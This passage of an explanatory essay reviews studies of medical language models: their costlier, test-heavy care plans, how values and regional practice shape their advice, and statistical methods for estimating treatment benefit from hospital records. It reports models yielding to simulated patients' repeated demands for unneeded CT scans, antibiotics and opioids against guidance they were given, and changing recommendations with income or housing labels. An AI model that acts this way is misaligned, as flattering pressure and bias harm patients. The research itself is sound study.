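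The largest gap between models and doctors appears in a cost study by Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues, described in Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The researchers gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote a treatment plan, and the researchers priced every test and referral at Medicare rates. The systems' plans cost $314 per visit on average, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Plans from systems built for medicine were no cheaper than those from general chatbots.

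TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) adds that the average cost ranged from $209 to $599 among the general-purpose systems. Tests accounted for about half of the cost difference between the systems and the physicians. In two-thirds of the visits, the physician had ordered no tests, but the systems added some in 45 to 79 percent of those visits, typically a standard set such as a blood count, metabolic panel and cholesterol test. Telling the systems to be careful with money reduced the cost but did not close the gap.

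Some of the additional care was probably worthwhile, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had omitted. The researchers still compare the overall pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but it does not show that the models learned it from defensive doctors, and the physicians in this study mostly ordered nothing.

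An Israeli study, *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026), found a more favourable result, with six commercial models recommending unnecessary tests in only 5.4 percent of cases. The difference may be due to the task, since judging whether a particular test is needed only requires accepting or rejecting it, while writing a whole plan requires choosing when to stop adding to it.

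The Israeli models' mistakes were concentrated on questions where doctors also disagree. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports the same pattern. Capacity, payment and habit influence doctors most on these questions. But mistakes are also hardest to define there, so the pattern would probably appear even if the models had learned nothing from supply-driven decisions.

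### When the patient insists

Gueta (2026), in *Asking the chatbot whether to get tested?*, notes that the Israeli researchers did not test how the models respond to a patient who keeps asking. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SycoEval-EM*, using 1,425 simulated emergency visits. One language model played a patient who asked for an unnecessary scan or drug and kept asking when refused. Another played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in its instructions. After ten exchanges, the 19 models playing the doctor had given in to 44.0 percent of requests for a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, 37.9 percent of requests for antibiotics for viral sinusitis, and 27.2 percent of requests for opioids for back pain.

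Individual models differed widely from the averages. Two never gave in, and one gave in every time. The patient's choice of tactic mattered much less. Expressing fear, citing a supposed medical study and three other approaches each worked in 35 to 39 percent of visits.

The models were given the guideline and started from the right answer, so this measures how easily they yield and is not good evidence of a habit learned from doctors. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may be partly responsible, since raters tend to like answers that agree with them. The spread between models makes this more plausible. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so if one model never yields and another always does, the difference probably comes from what each company did after that training.

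### Preventive care

The most direct evidence of a copied habit comes from *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026), which reused a 2017 survey of 137 primary-care physicians. The physicians had read about two imaginary patients and rated how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen recommended preventive services. Seven language models took the same survey, each answering as 137 physicians with a similar mix of ages, sexes and experience.

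The models ranked the services in much the same order as the physicians, with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anyone who knows which services save lives would produce a similar ranking, so this is weak evidence that the models repeat physicians' habits. The result for advice on diet, exercise and weight is stronger evidence. The original survey found that physicians gave this advice less attention than its expected benefit in years of life would justify. In short visits, 38 percent of the physicians gave it a high priority, compared with 8.8 percent of the simulated physicians. The models therefore underweighted the advice relative to its expected benefit, as the physicians did, but to a greater degree.

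However, the researchers had told the models to act as physicians and follow the standards of May 2017, so the models' choices partly reflected those instructions. Several models also chose services that would add more years of life per choice than those the physicians chose. And it is unclear how much of the physicians' habit was driven by supply. Counselling someone about diet takes time, which is a form of capacity, but doctors may also doubt that patients will follow the advice.

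### Whose values the advice reflects

Even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would need some way to weigh the outcomes against each other. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a 14-year-old boy who is short but within the normal range, and whose parents might want growth hormone for him. His hormone level peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. American doctors would generally consider that low because they regard anything above 10 as normal, but it would count as normal in many other countries, where the threshold is 7.

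Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a boy for whom two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres of height or nothing. They prompted it to respond as the treating doctor, the insurance company and the boy's parents in turn, and its assessment of the risks and benefits changed with the role. How much the boy values two centimetres is part of his need, whereas the insurer's view of the cost is about payment. A model can give advice based on either, and a family that receives only the final advice may be unable to tell which instructions the model followed.

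Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, has proposed collecting data on such judgements internationally. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) starts with triage because doctors already use AI for it. The proposed Clinical Decision Dynamics Study would record what professionals and lay people decide and what they think the right decision is. Differences between these could reveal a good deal about how supply affects decisions, but not about habits that doctors sincerely believe in.

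Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured values through decisions. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or letting him leave. They scored how each option affects four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between the patient and others). An option scores 1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 if it does neither. The researchers then fitted the equation

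ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*Δ*₁ + *w*₂*Δ*₂ + *w*₃*Δ*₃ + *w*₄*Δ*₄

Here *p* is how often a person or model chooses the first option, each *Δ* is the first option's score on one value minus the second option's, and each *w* is the weight that the person or model seems to give that value.

Most of the 12 models had weights within the range found among 25 American physicians. But the physicians typically split about 18 to 7 on a case, while most models gave the same answer nearly every time the researchers asked. The models were at least as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most as on the others.

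If every surgeon in Ohio followed one model, women in Elyria and Columbus might get the same advice about breast surgery, but that advice could still reflect one local custom rather than what each woman wants. The method also doesn't separate values from constraints such as supply. A doctor who saves the last bed for a sicker patient would appear to value justice, and so might a model instructed to save money.

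In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much a patient's stated preferences change a model's recommendations. Basu added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. All four models tested acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings changed by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu intended the results partly as data for proposed labels that would disclose a clinical model's values.

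This is a pilot study, with only two cases and a scale on which the models graded themselves. A small change in the advice may also be correct, since a patient's preference should not alter it much when one option is clearly better.

### Other explanations for the extra care

Simple imitation of doctors is a poor explanation for much of this evidence. A model that copied the average doctor would recommend about as much care as that doctor, but these models often recommend more. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, 86 percent of family doctors and 49 percent of psychiatrists recommended a counsellor for an imaginary patient with depression. The paper tested older language models, and most of them recommended a counsellor every time. A model that averaged the two professions would have done so between 49 and 86 percent of the time.

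Habits in the training data could still be responsible if medical writing recommends more care than doctors actually give. But there are other candidates.

Developers train language models to avoid causing harm, and people seldom blame a model for telling a worried person to see a doctor. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training for general helpfulness and harmlessness, with little attention to the downsides of unnecessary care, may explain their results, but they did not test this.

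Grading may also reward long answers. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, note that scoring schemes often penalise a missing test more heavily than an unnecessary one. Each addition a doctor makes takes time, money or a patient's patience, whereas a language model can list every test in the textbook without using any of these. In their study, primary-care physicians followed the recommendations in 50.5 percent of cases when working alone and in 70.0 percent after seeing an AI plan, mostly by adding things. If developers train models on exam questions and checklists scored in this way, the models may learn to favour complete answers.

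Missing information could have the same effect. Suppose 100 patients have identical written notes and 10 of them are seriously ill. A doctor at the bedside can see that 70 are clearly well, so she admits only the other 30. A model that has only the notes must treat all 100 alike. If a 10 percent risk is enough to justify admission, the model will recommend admitting everyone, including the 70 the doctor sent home. Training it on decisions based only on need would not change this.

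This explanation fits the cost study well, because the physicians there had met their patients, but it fits the other studies less well. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a resident physician who read the same notes as the models agreed with the hospital's admission decisions 83 percent of the time in a sample with a realistic mix of patients, compared with 43 to 58 percent for GPT-4-turbo. The resident may have had a better sense of which patients hospitals usually admit, but had no more information about these patients than the model did. The physicians in Gourabathina and colleagues' study also had only the written case.

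Finally, the doctors' decisions, rather than the model's, may depart from need. The Thai hospital admitted about one heart-failure patient in ten, so a model that recommended admission for everyone who would benefit would seem to recommend it far too often.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

Each explanation predicts something different, so a researcher could test them by changing one thing at a time.

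| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Habits in medical text or notes | Train copies of one model on notes from hospitals with many beds and with few | The copies give different advice about the same patient |
| Cautious fine-tuning | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning | Most of the extra care appears afterwards |
| Grading that rewards completeness | Penalise unnecessary tests as heavily as missing ones during training | Most of the extra tests disappear |
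| Missing information | Add what the doctor saw and knew | The gap between model and doctor narrows |

A simpler experiment needs no training. A researcher could write several versions of the case of the man with heart failure, identical except for the region, the number of free beds or the way the hospital is paid. For each version, the model would estimate how much he would gain from admission and, separately, recommend whether to admit him. A full ward can reasonably change the recommendation, because someone sicker may need the bed, but it should not change the estimate. If the estimate rises when the ward is empty or the hospital earns a fee for each admission, it reflects supply as well as need. A broken hip would be a useful comparison, as it was in the Dartmouth maps.

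This test would not detect a habit that the model applies everywhere. A model that had learned a generous American threshold for admission might give the same inflated estimate of the benefit in every version. Detecting that requires an independent estimate.

Avnat and colleagues ran part of the experiment by varying the doctor's time. They described the same patient in either a 40-minute visit or a 20-minute visit with five minutes left for prevention. For the first patient, the typical number of services the models gave high priority fell from between 11 and 12 in the longer visit to 4 in the shorter one. This is a sensible response to a stated limit, because the survey question was about what to discuss during that visit. The result does not show what capacity the models' answers reflect when the prompt doesn't mention it.

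*Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, from UCSF CODEX, describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases that kept the symptoms the same but varied labels such as income, housing and race. The models' recommendations often changed with the labels. For example, they were much more likely to send patients labelled as homeless for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even when these were not clinically necessary. The test doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because income affects health and access to follow-up care as well as ability to pay.

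Bergamaschi and colleagues came closest to varying the region. They compared the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and wrote 731 pairs of cases on points where the two editions differ. Seven of Google's Gemini models followed the American recommendations more often than the international ones, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. In the international cases, a model might use British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but apply diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States.

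This is good evidence that what counts as normal care in a model's answers depends partly on where its training text comes from. Giving the models the correct edition to read cut the gap to 5.4 points, so much of the gap came from what they had learned or defaulted to beforehand. The remaining gap suggests that the international cases may also have been somewhat harder. The experiment varied written recommendations, which can differ because of evidence, cost or tradition, but it did not vary bed supply or payment. It therefore shows that models can pick up regional conventions, but not that supply drove those conventions.

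A model that defaults to American practice can still give usable advice elsewhere. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers found an off-the-shelf model's suggestions in Kenyan primary-care clinics largely appropriate to the local context. But a model can avoid suggesting a scanner that the clinic doesn't have and still apply a foreign threshold for treatment. Detecting that threshold requires a better standard than whether the advice seems reasonable. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a trial at two Nigerian clinics that came closer to such a standard. The physicians who judged the care plans also examined and treated the patients, and they didn't know which plans a model had helped to revise. Laboratory tests showed which patients had certain common conditions.

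## How can benefit be separated from supply in records of past care?

When supply changes treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient, it misleads a system that imitates doctors, but it can help a researcher who also knows what happened to the patients. If a ward has free beds on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, doctors will admit some people on Tuesday whom they would have sent home on Wednesday. The two days' patients should be about equally ill, so if they fare differently, the admissions are probably the reason. Comparing the two days is close to running an experiment, although the comparison can fail in ways that a real experiment would not.

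### Dividing deaths by admissions

In the earlier example of two imaginary hospitals, A admits everyone with a severity above 0.4 and B everyone above 0.8, while admission helps only above 0.7. We will assume that patients between 0.4 and 0.7 have a 5 percent risk of dying whether or not they are admitted. Between 0.7 and 0.8, the risk is 20 percent without admission and 12 percent with it.

| Severity | Patients at each hospital | Deaths at A (all admitted) | Deaths at B (all sent home) | Fall in risk per admission |
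|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 300 | 15 | 15 | 0 points |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 12 | 20 | 8 points |
| Whole band | 400 | 27 | 35 | 2 points |

Both hospitals treat everyone else alike, so their other deaths should be equal. A admits 400 more people than B and has 8 fewer deaths, which means that each extra admission lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points on average. Statisticians call this the Wald estimate, after Abraham Wald:

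effect = (E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]) / (E[*T* | *Z* = 1] − E[*T* | *Z* = 0])

Here *Y* is 1 if the patient dies, *T* is 1 if the patient is admitted, and the instrument *Z* is 1 if the patient arrives at A and 0 if the patient arrives at B.

The formula also works when the instrument changes treatment for only some patients. Suppose one ambulance company takes 70 percent of its patients to A and the rest to B, and another does the reverse. Per 1,000 patients, the first company's patients have 480 admissions and the second's have 320. In the band between 0.4 and 0.8, the first company's patients have 29.4 deaths and the second's have 32.6. Dividing the difference of 3.2 deaths by the difference of 160 admissions gives 2 points again.

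For this to work, the instrument must change the chance of treatment. It must also be unrelated to how ill the patients are, which would not be true if ambulance crews took the worst cases to A. It must affect the outcome only through the treatment, so A cannot have better nurses as well as more beds. Finally, it must push everybody's treatment in the same direction, so A must not send home anyone whom B would have admitted. This last condition is called monotonicity. A researcher can check the first condition in the data and partly check the second by comparing the patients' recorded characteristics. The other two must be justified mostly by argument.

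Even a perfect instrument provides information only about patients whose treatment it changes. Both hospitals admit every patient above 0.8, so their records cannot show how much those patients gain from admission.

The average can also mislead. A manager who thinks a bed is worth using only for a gain of at least 3 points would see the average gain of 2 points and stop all 400 admissions, and 8 more people would die. Splitting the patients by severity avoids this mistake by showing no benefit for 300 of them and a large one for the other 100. But if benefit depended on something nobody recorded, the researcher would have only the average.

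### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer made such a split with real patients. Their data cover 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They studied how doctors decide whether to test a patient for a blocked heart artery, either with a stress test (usually exercise on a treadmill under monitoring) or with catheterisation. In an appendix to the study (2021), they put the cost of a stress test at around $4,000 and a catheterisation at nearly $30,000. Doctors tested patients at 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of those tested then had a stent or bypass surgery.

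The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. They then sorted patients who were not in the training data by predicted risk. On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which American health economists would usually consider acceptable. But the cost was $1,352,466 in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and $46,017 in the highest fifth. Sixty-two percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. The researchers took the benefit of treatment from clinical trials, though they report that other plausible values lead to the same conclusion.

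Doctors tested only 38.3 percent of patients in the highest-risk group. This does not prove that the doctors were wrong, because they could see the patients and so had information that was missing from the model's data. If the model's predictions were right, testing the other high-risk patients would have found 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as the doctors found in the same data, which is not believable. When the researchers added heart tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The tracing was a hidden confounder, meaning something missing from the model's data that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

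Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test if the chance of a serious heart problem in that period reaches 2 percent. In the untested group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6 percent died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis that a blood test confirmed. This group was only about 0.15 percent of untested patients, but rates stayed above 2 percent even at much lower levels of predicted risk.

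Doctors seem not to have suspected heart trouble in some high-risk patients, who had neither a test nor a heart tracing. Of these patients, 4.3 percent had a serious heart problem within the month. If the doctors had known of the danger but judged the patients too frail for an invasive procedure, they would still have ordered a tracing, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing drugs.

For more direct evidence, the researchers used changes in staff at the triage desk. One nurse may tell the doctor that a patient is sweating, while another may attribute it to the weather. The records showed when shifts began and ended, but not who was on duty. The researchers therefore used the share of other patients tested on the same shift as the instrument, and compared visits at the same hour, on the same day of the week and in the same season. Patients' age, sex, income and heart risk factors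 were similar on high-testing and low-testing shifts, though a small difference in predicted risk remained.

As at hospital A, extra testing had little effect on average but greatly benefited a few patients. Patients on high-testing shifts did not live longer on average. Among high-risk patients, however, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points (32 percent) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts.

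The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. On Monday evenings, the 10 percent of shifts with the highest testing rates tested 19.9 percent of the highest-risk patients, and the 10 percent with the lowest rates tested 16.8 percent. If about 3 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, roughly four in five of those tests would have saved a life, which is implausible. Another way of ranking the shifts gives a much wider gap, from 5.8 to 32.3 percent, which implies a more believable 9 lives saved per 100 extra tests. But that ranking appears to count a patient's own test towards the shift's rate, which would exaggerate the gap.

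Either the true fall in deaths is smaller than 2.5 points, or the triage teams helped in other ways too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue against the second possibility on the grounds that a better team should also have helped low-risk patients, and they found no sign of that. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a nurse who recognises heart trouble quickly may also get the patient aspirin and a monitor sooner, which would help only people with heart trouble.

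### Why paying for less testing would cut useful tests too

Since most of the tests were poor value, an insurer might want to cut the fee for them. Under the threshold rule, this would reduce doctors' private gain from testing, and they would stop testing the patients who seemed least worth testing. But they would choose those patients using their own estimates of risk, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer found were often wrong. The best prediction of whether doctors would test used 49 facts, while the best prediction of the test result used 224. Doctors also relied too much on textbook symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than patients without it at the same predicted risk.

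Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 2 percent risk, but the doctor estimates it at 8 percent. The doctor also sees a patient with nausea and puts the risk at 3 percent when it is actually 12 percent. If a lower fee raises the doctor's threshold for testing from 2 to 5 percent, the doctor stops testing the patient with nausea but still tests the one with chest pain.

Something like this seems to happen when doctors test less. On the lowest-testing shifts, they tested 0.4 percent of the lowest-risk patients instead of 3.0 percent, a fall of 87 percent. They tested 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients instead of 32.3 percent, a fall of 82 percent. The ranking of shifts has the weakness already mentioned, but the researchers found the same pattern when they compared hospital regions in national Medicare data, where one patient's test hardly affects the ranking.

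When Danish doctors decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection, the laboratory results arrive days later. The record therefore shows who had a bacterial infection, whether or not the doctor treated it. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, used these results to simulate two policies that would each cut prescriptions by about a quarter. In the simulation, giving doctors a machine's prediction for each patient preserved more of the useful care than strengthening their incentive not to prescribe. Doctors would treat 13.2 percent fewer bacterial infections with the predictions and 20.0 percent fewer with the stronger incentive.

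A developer faces the same problem as the insurer. If the developer raised the threshold for recommending tests in a model trained to imitate doctors, the model would recommend fewer tests but would still rank patients as the doctors did.

### When the intensive-care unit is full

The number of free beds is the most obvious instrument for studying admission to intensive care. British hospitals suit it because they have few intensive-care beds, 6.6 per 100,000 people compared with a European average of 11.5. In *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018) followed 12,380 ward patients in 48 hospitals whom intensive-care staff assessed after their condition worsened. Of those who moved to intensive care within four hours, 36.7 percent died within 90 days, compared with 28.6 percent of the rest. The patients who moved quickly had been sicker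 to begin with, and after adjustment for recorded severity the two groups did about equally well.

The researchers suspected that this adjustment left out things a doctor notices just by looking at a patient, so they compared patients by how many intensive-care beds were free when each was assessed.

| Free beds | Average severity score | Admitted within four hours | Died within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
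| Two or more | 15.2 | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| One | 15.1 | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| None | 15.2 | 8.8% | 31.6% |

The severity scores are almost identical, as they should be if the number of free beds is a matter of chance. Between the first and last rows, mortality differs by 1.6 percentage points and admission by 12.4. Dividing the first difference by the second gives a Wald estimate, which suggests that prompt admission lowers the risk of death by about 13 points. The researchers' full model, which adjusts for age, infection and season, estimates a reduction of 7.4 points, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

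For patients whom the assessor had recommended for intensive care, Harris and colleagues estimate a larger benefit of 16.2 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 31. That estimate looks fragile given the unadjusted mortality, which was 35.0 percent with two or more free beds, 41.8 percent with one and 35.9 percent with none. If delay were killing these patients, mortality should have been highest with no free beds, since only 23 percent of them got a bed promptly when the unit was full, compared with 53 percent when it had room.

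A full unit may also harm patients directly, so the number of free beds could affect deaths other than through admission. Under the Wald formula, each percentage point of mortality caused directly by crowding would add about 8 points to the apparent benefit of admission, because free beds changed the admission rate by only 12.4 points.

Harris and colleagues answer that crowding inside the unit cannot have affected the two-thirds of patients who never entered it. But when the unit is full, the rest of the hospital is often busy too, so the ward nurses and the assessment team also have less time for each patient.

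Other studies suggest that the danger is real. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* found that COVID-19 patients in American veterans' hospitals had nearly twice the risk of death if they were in intensive care at times of peak demand. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* also links fuller units to more deaths, but does not establish whether crowding caused them. A pandemic is an extreme case, and the patients who reach intensive care at its peak may be sicker in ways the records don't show.

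Salazar, Passarella and colleagues (2025) studied crowding in ordinary times in *The association of NICU capacity strain with neonatal mortality and morbidity*, which covered 64,647 infants in neonatal intensive care in South Carolina. They measured how many high-risk babies a unit had on the day before each birth, relative to its usual number. In the raw figures, babies born at the most crowded times did better than others. Once the researchers compared each hospital with itself and adjusted for the babies' condition, death or serious complications were 14 percent more common at the most crowded times than at quiet ones. They found no such link when they counted the day's new admissions instead. These results do not affect Seth Freedman's finding that empty cots lead to more admissions, but a researcher who used empty cots to measure how much admission helps babies would have to separate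 the effect of admission from the effect of crowding.

### Who gains from intensive care

Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, used the British data again to study which patients benefit from transfer. They paired similar patients, one assessed when many beds were free (typically seven) and the other when few were (typically two). Doctors transferred 43.4 percent of the patients assessed when many beds were free and 33.1 percent of those assessed when few were.

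| Method | Apparent effect of transfer on 28-day mortality |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 13.1 points higher |
| Adjusted for recorded characteristics | 7.4 points higher |
| Free beds as an instrument | 4.9 points lower |

A model trained on the first two rows would learn that intensive care increases the risk of death. The estimate in the third row has the expected sign, but its confidence interval runs from 26 points lower to 17 points higher, so it mainly shows how untrustworthy the other two are.

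To estimate the effect of transfer for different kinds of patient, Grieve and colleagues focused on patients whose doctors were so undecided that one more free bed would change the decision. Suppose a patient's recorded condition weakly favours transfer, but the doctor transfers him only once a third bed becomes free. The unrecorded reasons against transfer must have been just strong enough to prevent it until then. Repeating this reasoning at different numbers of free beds lets the researchers estimate the unrecorded part of the decision and allow for it when predicting deaths.

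By this method, the estimated benefit of transfer rises with severity. Transfer seems to raise mortality by 3.7 percentage points for patients with the mildest score on a standard warning scale, and to lower it by 25.4 points for those near the top of the scale. The estimates also suggest that doctors chose fairly well, since transfer lowered mortality by 10.1 points for the patients they transferred and would have raised it by 3.3 points for those they did not. Every estimate except the one near the top of the scale is compatible with no effect.

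The sickest patients do not always benefit most from treatment. *Risk adjustment or Risky Business* (McCullough and Somanchi, 2019) estimated how much individual patients with advanced heart failure gain from a mechanical heart pump. On average, the pump raised one-year survival by 12 percentage points among those who received it, compared with about 20 points in trials. More than one in six patients may have been worse off with it. The sickest tended to gain least (the correlation between severity and benefit was −0.46), and some were probably too ill to survive the operation. These estimates adjust only for recorded characteristics, so unrecorded frailty could explain part of the pattern. McCullough and Somanchi planned to check the estimates using instrumental variables, including distance to a hospital that implants pumps and differences in payment.

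### Distance and the doctor on duty

Distance is a popular instrument because people rarely choose where to live based on how close a particular intensive-care unit is. *Resource-rich Intensive Care Units vs. Standard Intensive Care Units on Patient Mortality* takes the distance from a patient's home to the nearest well-resourced unit and subtracts the distance to the nearest unit of any kind. If the result is zero, the closest unit is a well-resourced one. Without the subtraction, a farmer who lives an hour from every hospital would look the same as someone who lives near a standard unit but an hour from a well-resourced one.

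The instrument cannot remove every difference between places. Well-resourced units are often in cities, where people may be richer, smoke less or reach any doctor sooner. Comparing recorded characteristics, as the study does, cannot reveal unrecorded differences. A large hospital may also have better surgeons and laboratories, in which case the instrument measures the effect of the whole hospital.

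Comparing patients by which doctor was on duty avoids most of these problems, since patients in an emergency seldom choose who sees them. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) compared doctors within the American veterans' health system. Medical Economics (2024) reports that the study used records of more than 2.1 million visits and looked at patients with chest pain, breathlessness or abdominal pain. Patients who saw a doctor with a high admission rate were no sicker than those who saw a doctor with a low one. They were nearly twice as likely to be admitted, but no less likely to die. Nearly a fifth of admitted patients went home within 24 hours, which also suggests that many admissions were unnecessary.

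That is good evidence against the average extra admission, but as with hospital A, a few patients may have gained a good deal. It also depends on all doctors ranking patients in roughly the same way and differing only in where they draw the line. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu tested this condition on radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they should have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. The less skilled radiologists seem to have diagnosed pneumonia more freely because they knew they might overlook cases.

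Differences in skill can reverse the sign of a Wald estimate. Suppose two doctors each see 100 similar patients, ten of whom have a 40 percent risk of dying at home and a 10 percent risk on the ward, while admission makes no difference to the others. The first doctor admits only those ten, and one of them dies on average. The second is less sure and admits 20 patients, including only six of the ten, so on average 2.2 of the ten die. The second doctor therefore has ten more admissions and 1.2 more deaths. The Wald estimate is a 12-point increase in the risk of death for each admission, even though admission harmed nobody.

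Researchers can reduce this danger by comparing doctors of similar skill, if they can measure skill, or by checking whether doctors who admit more patients also miss fewer serious cases. Neither method is routine. The doctor's specialty is a related instrument with the same weakness, since specialists in different fields may well disagree about which patients to admit as well as how many. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* used specialty as an instrument for 8,201 patients whom doctors considered for intensive care, and found no significant effect of admission on deaths in hospital.

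### From estimates to a policy

Researchers who want to choose between policies have to estimate how each would have worked. Doing this with records of decisions made under another policy is called off-policy evaluation. A common method is to weight past outcomes by the chance of the treatment:

*V*(*π*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*π*(*T*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ) / *π*₀(*T*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ)] *U*ᵢ

Here *V* is the estimated value of the new policy *π*, and *n* is the number of patients. As before, *π*₀ is the doctors' own policy, and for each patient *i*, *X* is the record, *T* is the treatment and *U* is how good the result was. A patient counts for more if the new policy would often choose the treatment they received but the doctors seldom did.

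In the pooled records of hospitals A and B, 200 patients have a severity between 0.7 and 0.8. The 100 at A were admitted to the ward and 12 died, while the 100 at B were sent home and 20 died. Counting each of A's patients twice gives 24 deaths for a policy that admits all 200. Counting each of B's patients twice gives 40 for a policy that sends them all home. Both figures are right because which hospital patients reached had nothing to do with how ill they were.

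This calculation is possible because the two hospitals disagreed, which is also why the imitator's score was a useless 0.5. If both had used B's threshold, nobody in the band would have been admitted, and there would be no admitted patients to weight. The same problem arises whenever all doctors follow the same custom, because their records contain no evidence about the alternative.

The method fails when doctors act on something missing from the record. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but half of them look grey and ill. The grey patients have a 30 percent risk of dying if sent home and a 20 percent risk if admitted. For the others, the risks are 10 and 5 percent. Doctors admit 80 of the grey patients and 20 of the others. Of the 100 patients admitted, 17 die, compared with 14 of the 100 sent home. Weighting therefore makes sending everyone home look safer, although 40 of the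 200 would die if all were sent home and 25 if all were admitted.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical policy learned in this way is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care stays through reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward over a series of actions. The system sorted patients' conditions into 750 types, chose one of 25 combinations of doses every four hours, and received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if not. The researchers tested it on records from other American hospitals and estimated that its policy would earn more reward than the doctors'. Patients whose actual doses had been close to its recommendations died least often.

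The AI Clinician improved on copying doctors because its objective included the patient's survival, but critics doubted that the records could support the conclusion. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 that evaluations of this kind can depend on very few patients. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, one every four hours, and a patient's weight in the evaluation is the product of the weights for all 18. If doctors agreed with the system half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 262,144 would have received its full course of treatment. The result can then be determined by a few patients with very large weights.

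Hidden confounders are the other difficulty. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose circulation is failing, which they judge partly from signs that a four-hourly summary leaves out. Mortality may also have been low among patients whose doses matched the recommendations simply because those patients were easy to treat. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the system's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned to treat them safely.

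Later work has tended to ask narrower questions, such as when to start a single drug, which is easier to evaluate than a long series of doses. In 2025, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues published a policy for when to add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. Under the policy, 87 percent of patients would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors gave it to 31 percent. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice were less likely to die. But the hospitals that start vasopressin early may also provide better care in other ways, and because the policy is so far from ordinary practice, its evaluation depends heavily on the minority of patients who happened to receive what it recommends. A randomised trial could settle whether following the policy reduces deaths.

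### Bounds when something is missing

A researcher can calculate how wrong the answer might be instead of assuming that the record is complete. The economist Charles Manski developed the most cautious version of this approach. Of the 200 patients with identical records, 100 were admitted, and 17 of them died. Nobody knows how many of the other 100, who were sent home, would have died if they had been admitted. If none would have, admitting everyone leads to 17 deaths in 200, or 8.5 percent. If all would have, the figure is 58.5 percent. The same calculation for sending everyone home gives a range of 7 to 57 percent. These bounds are certainly correct, but the two ranges overlap too much to help a doctor choose.

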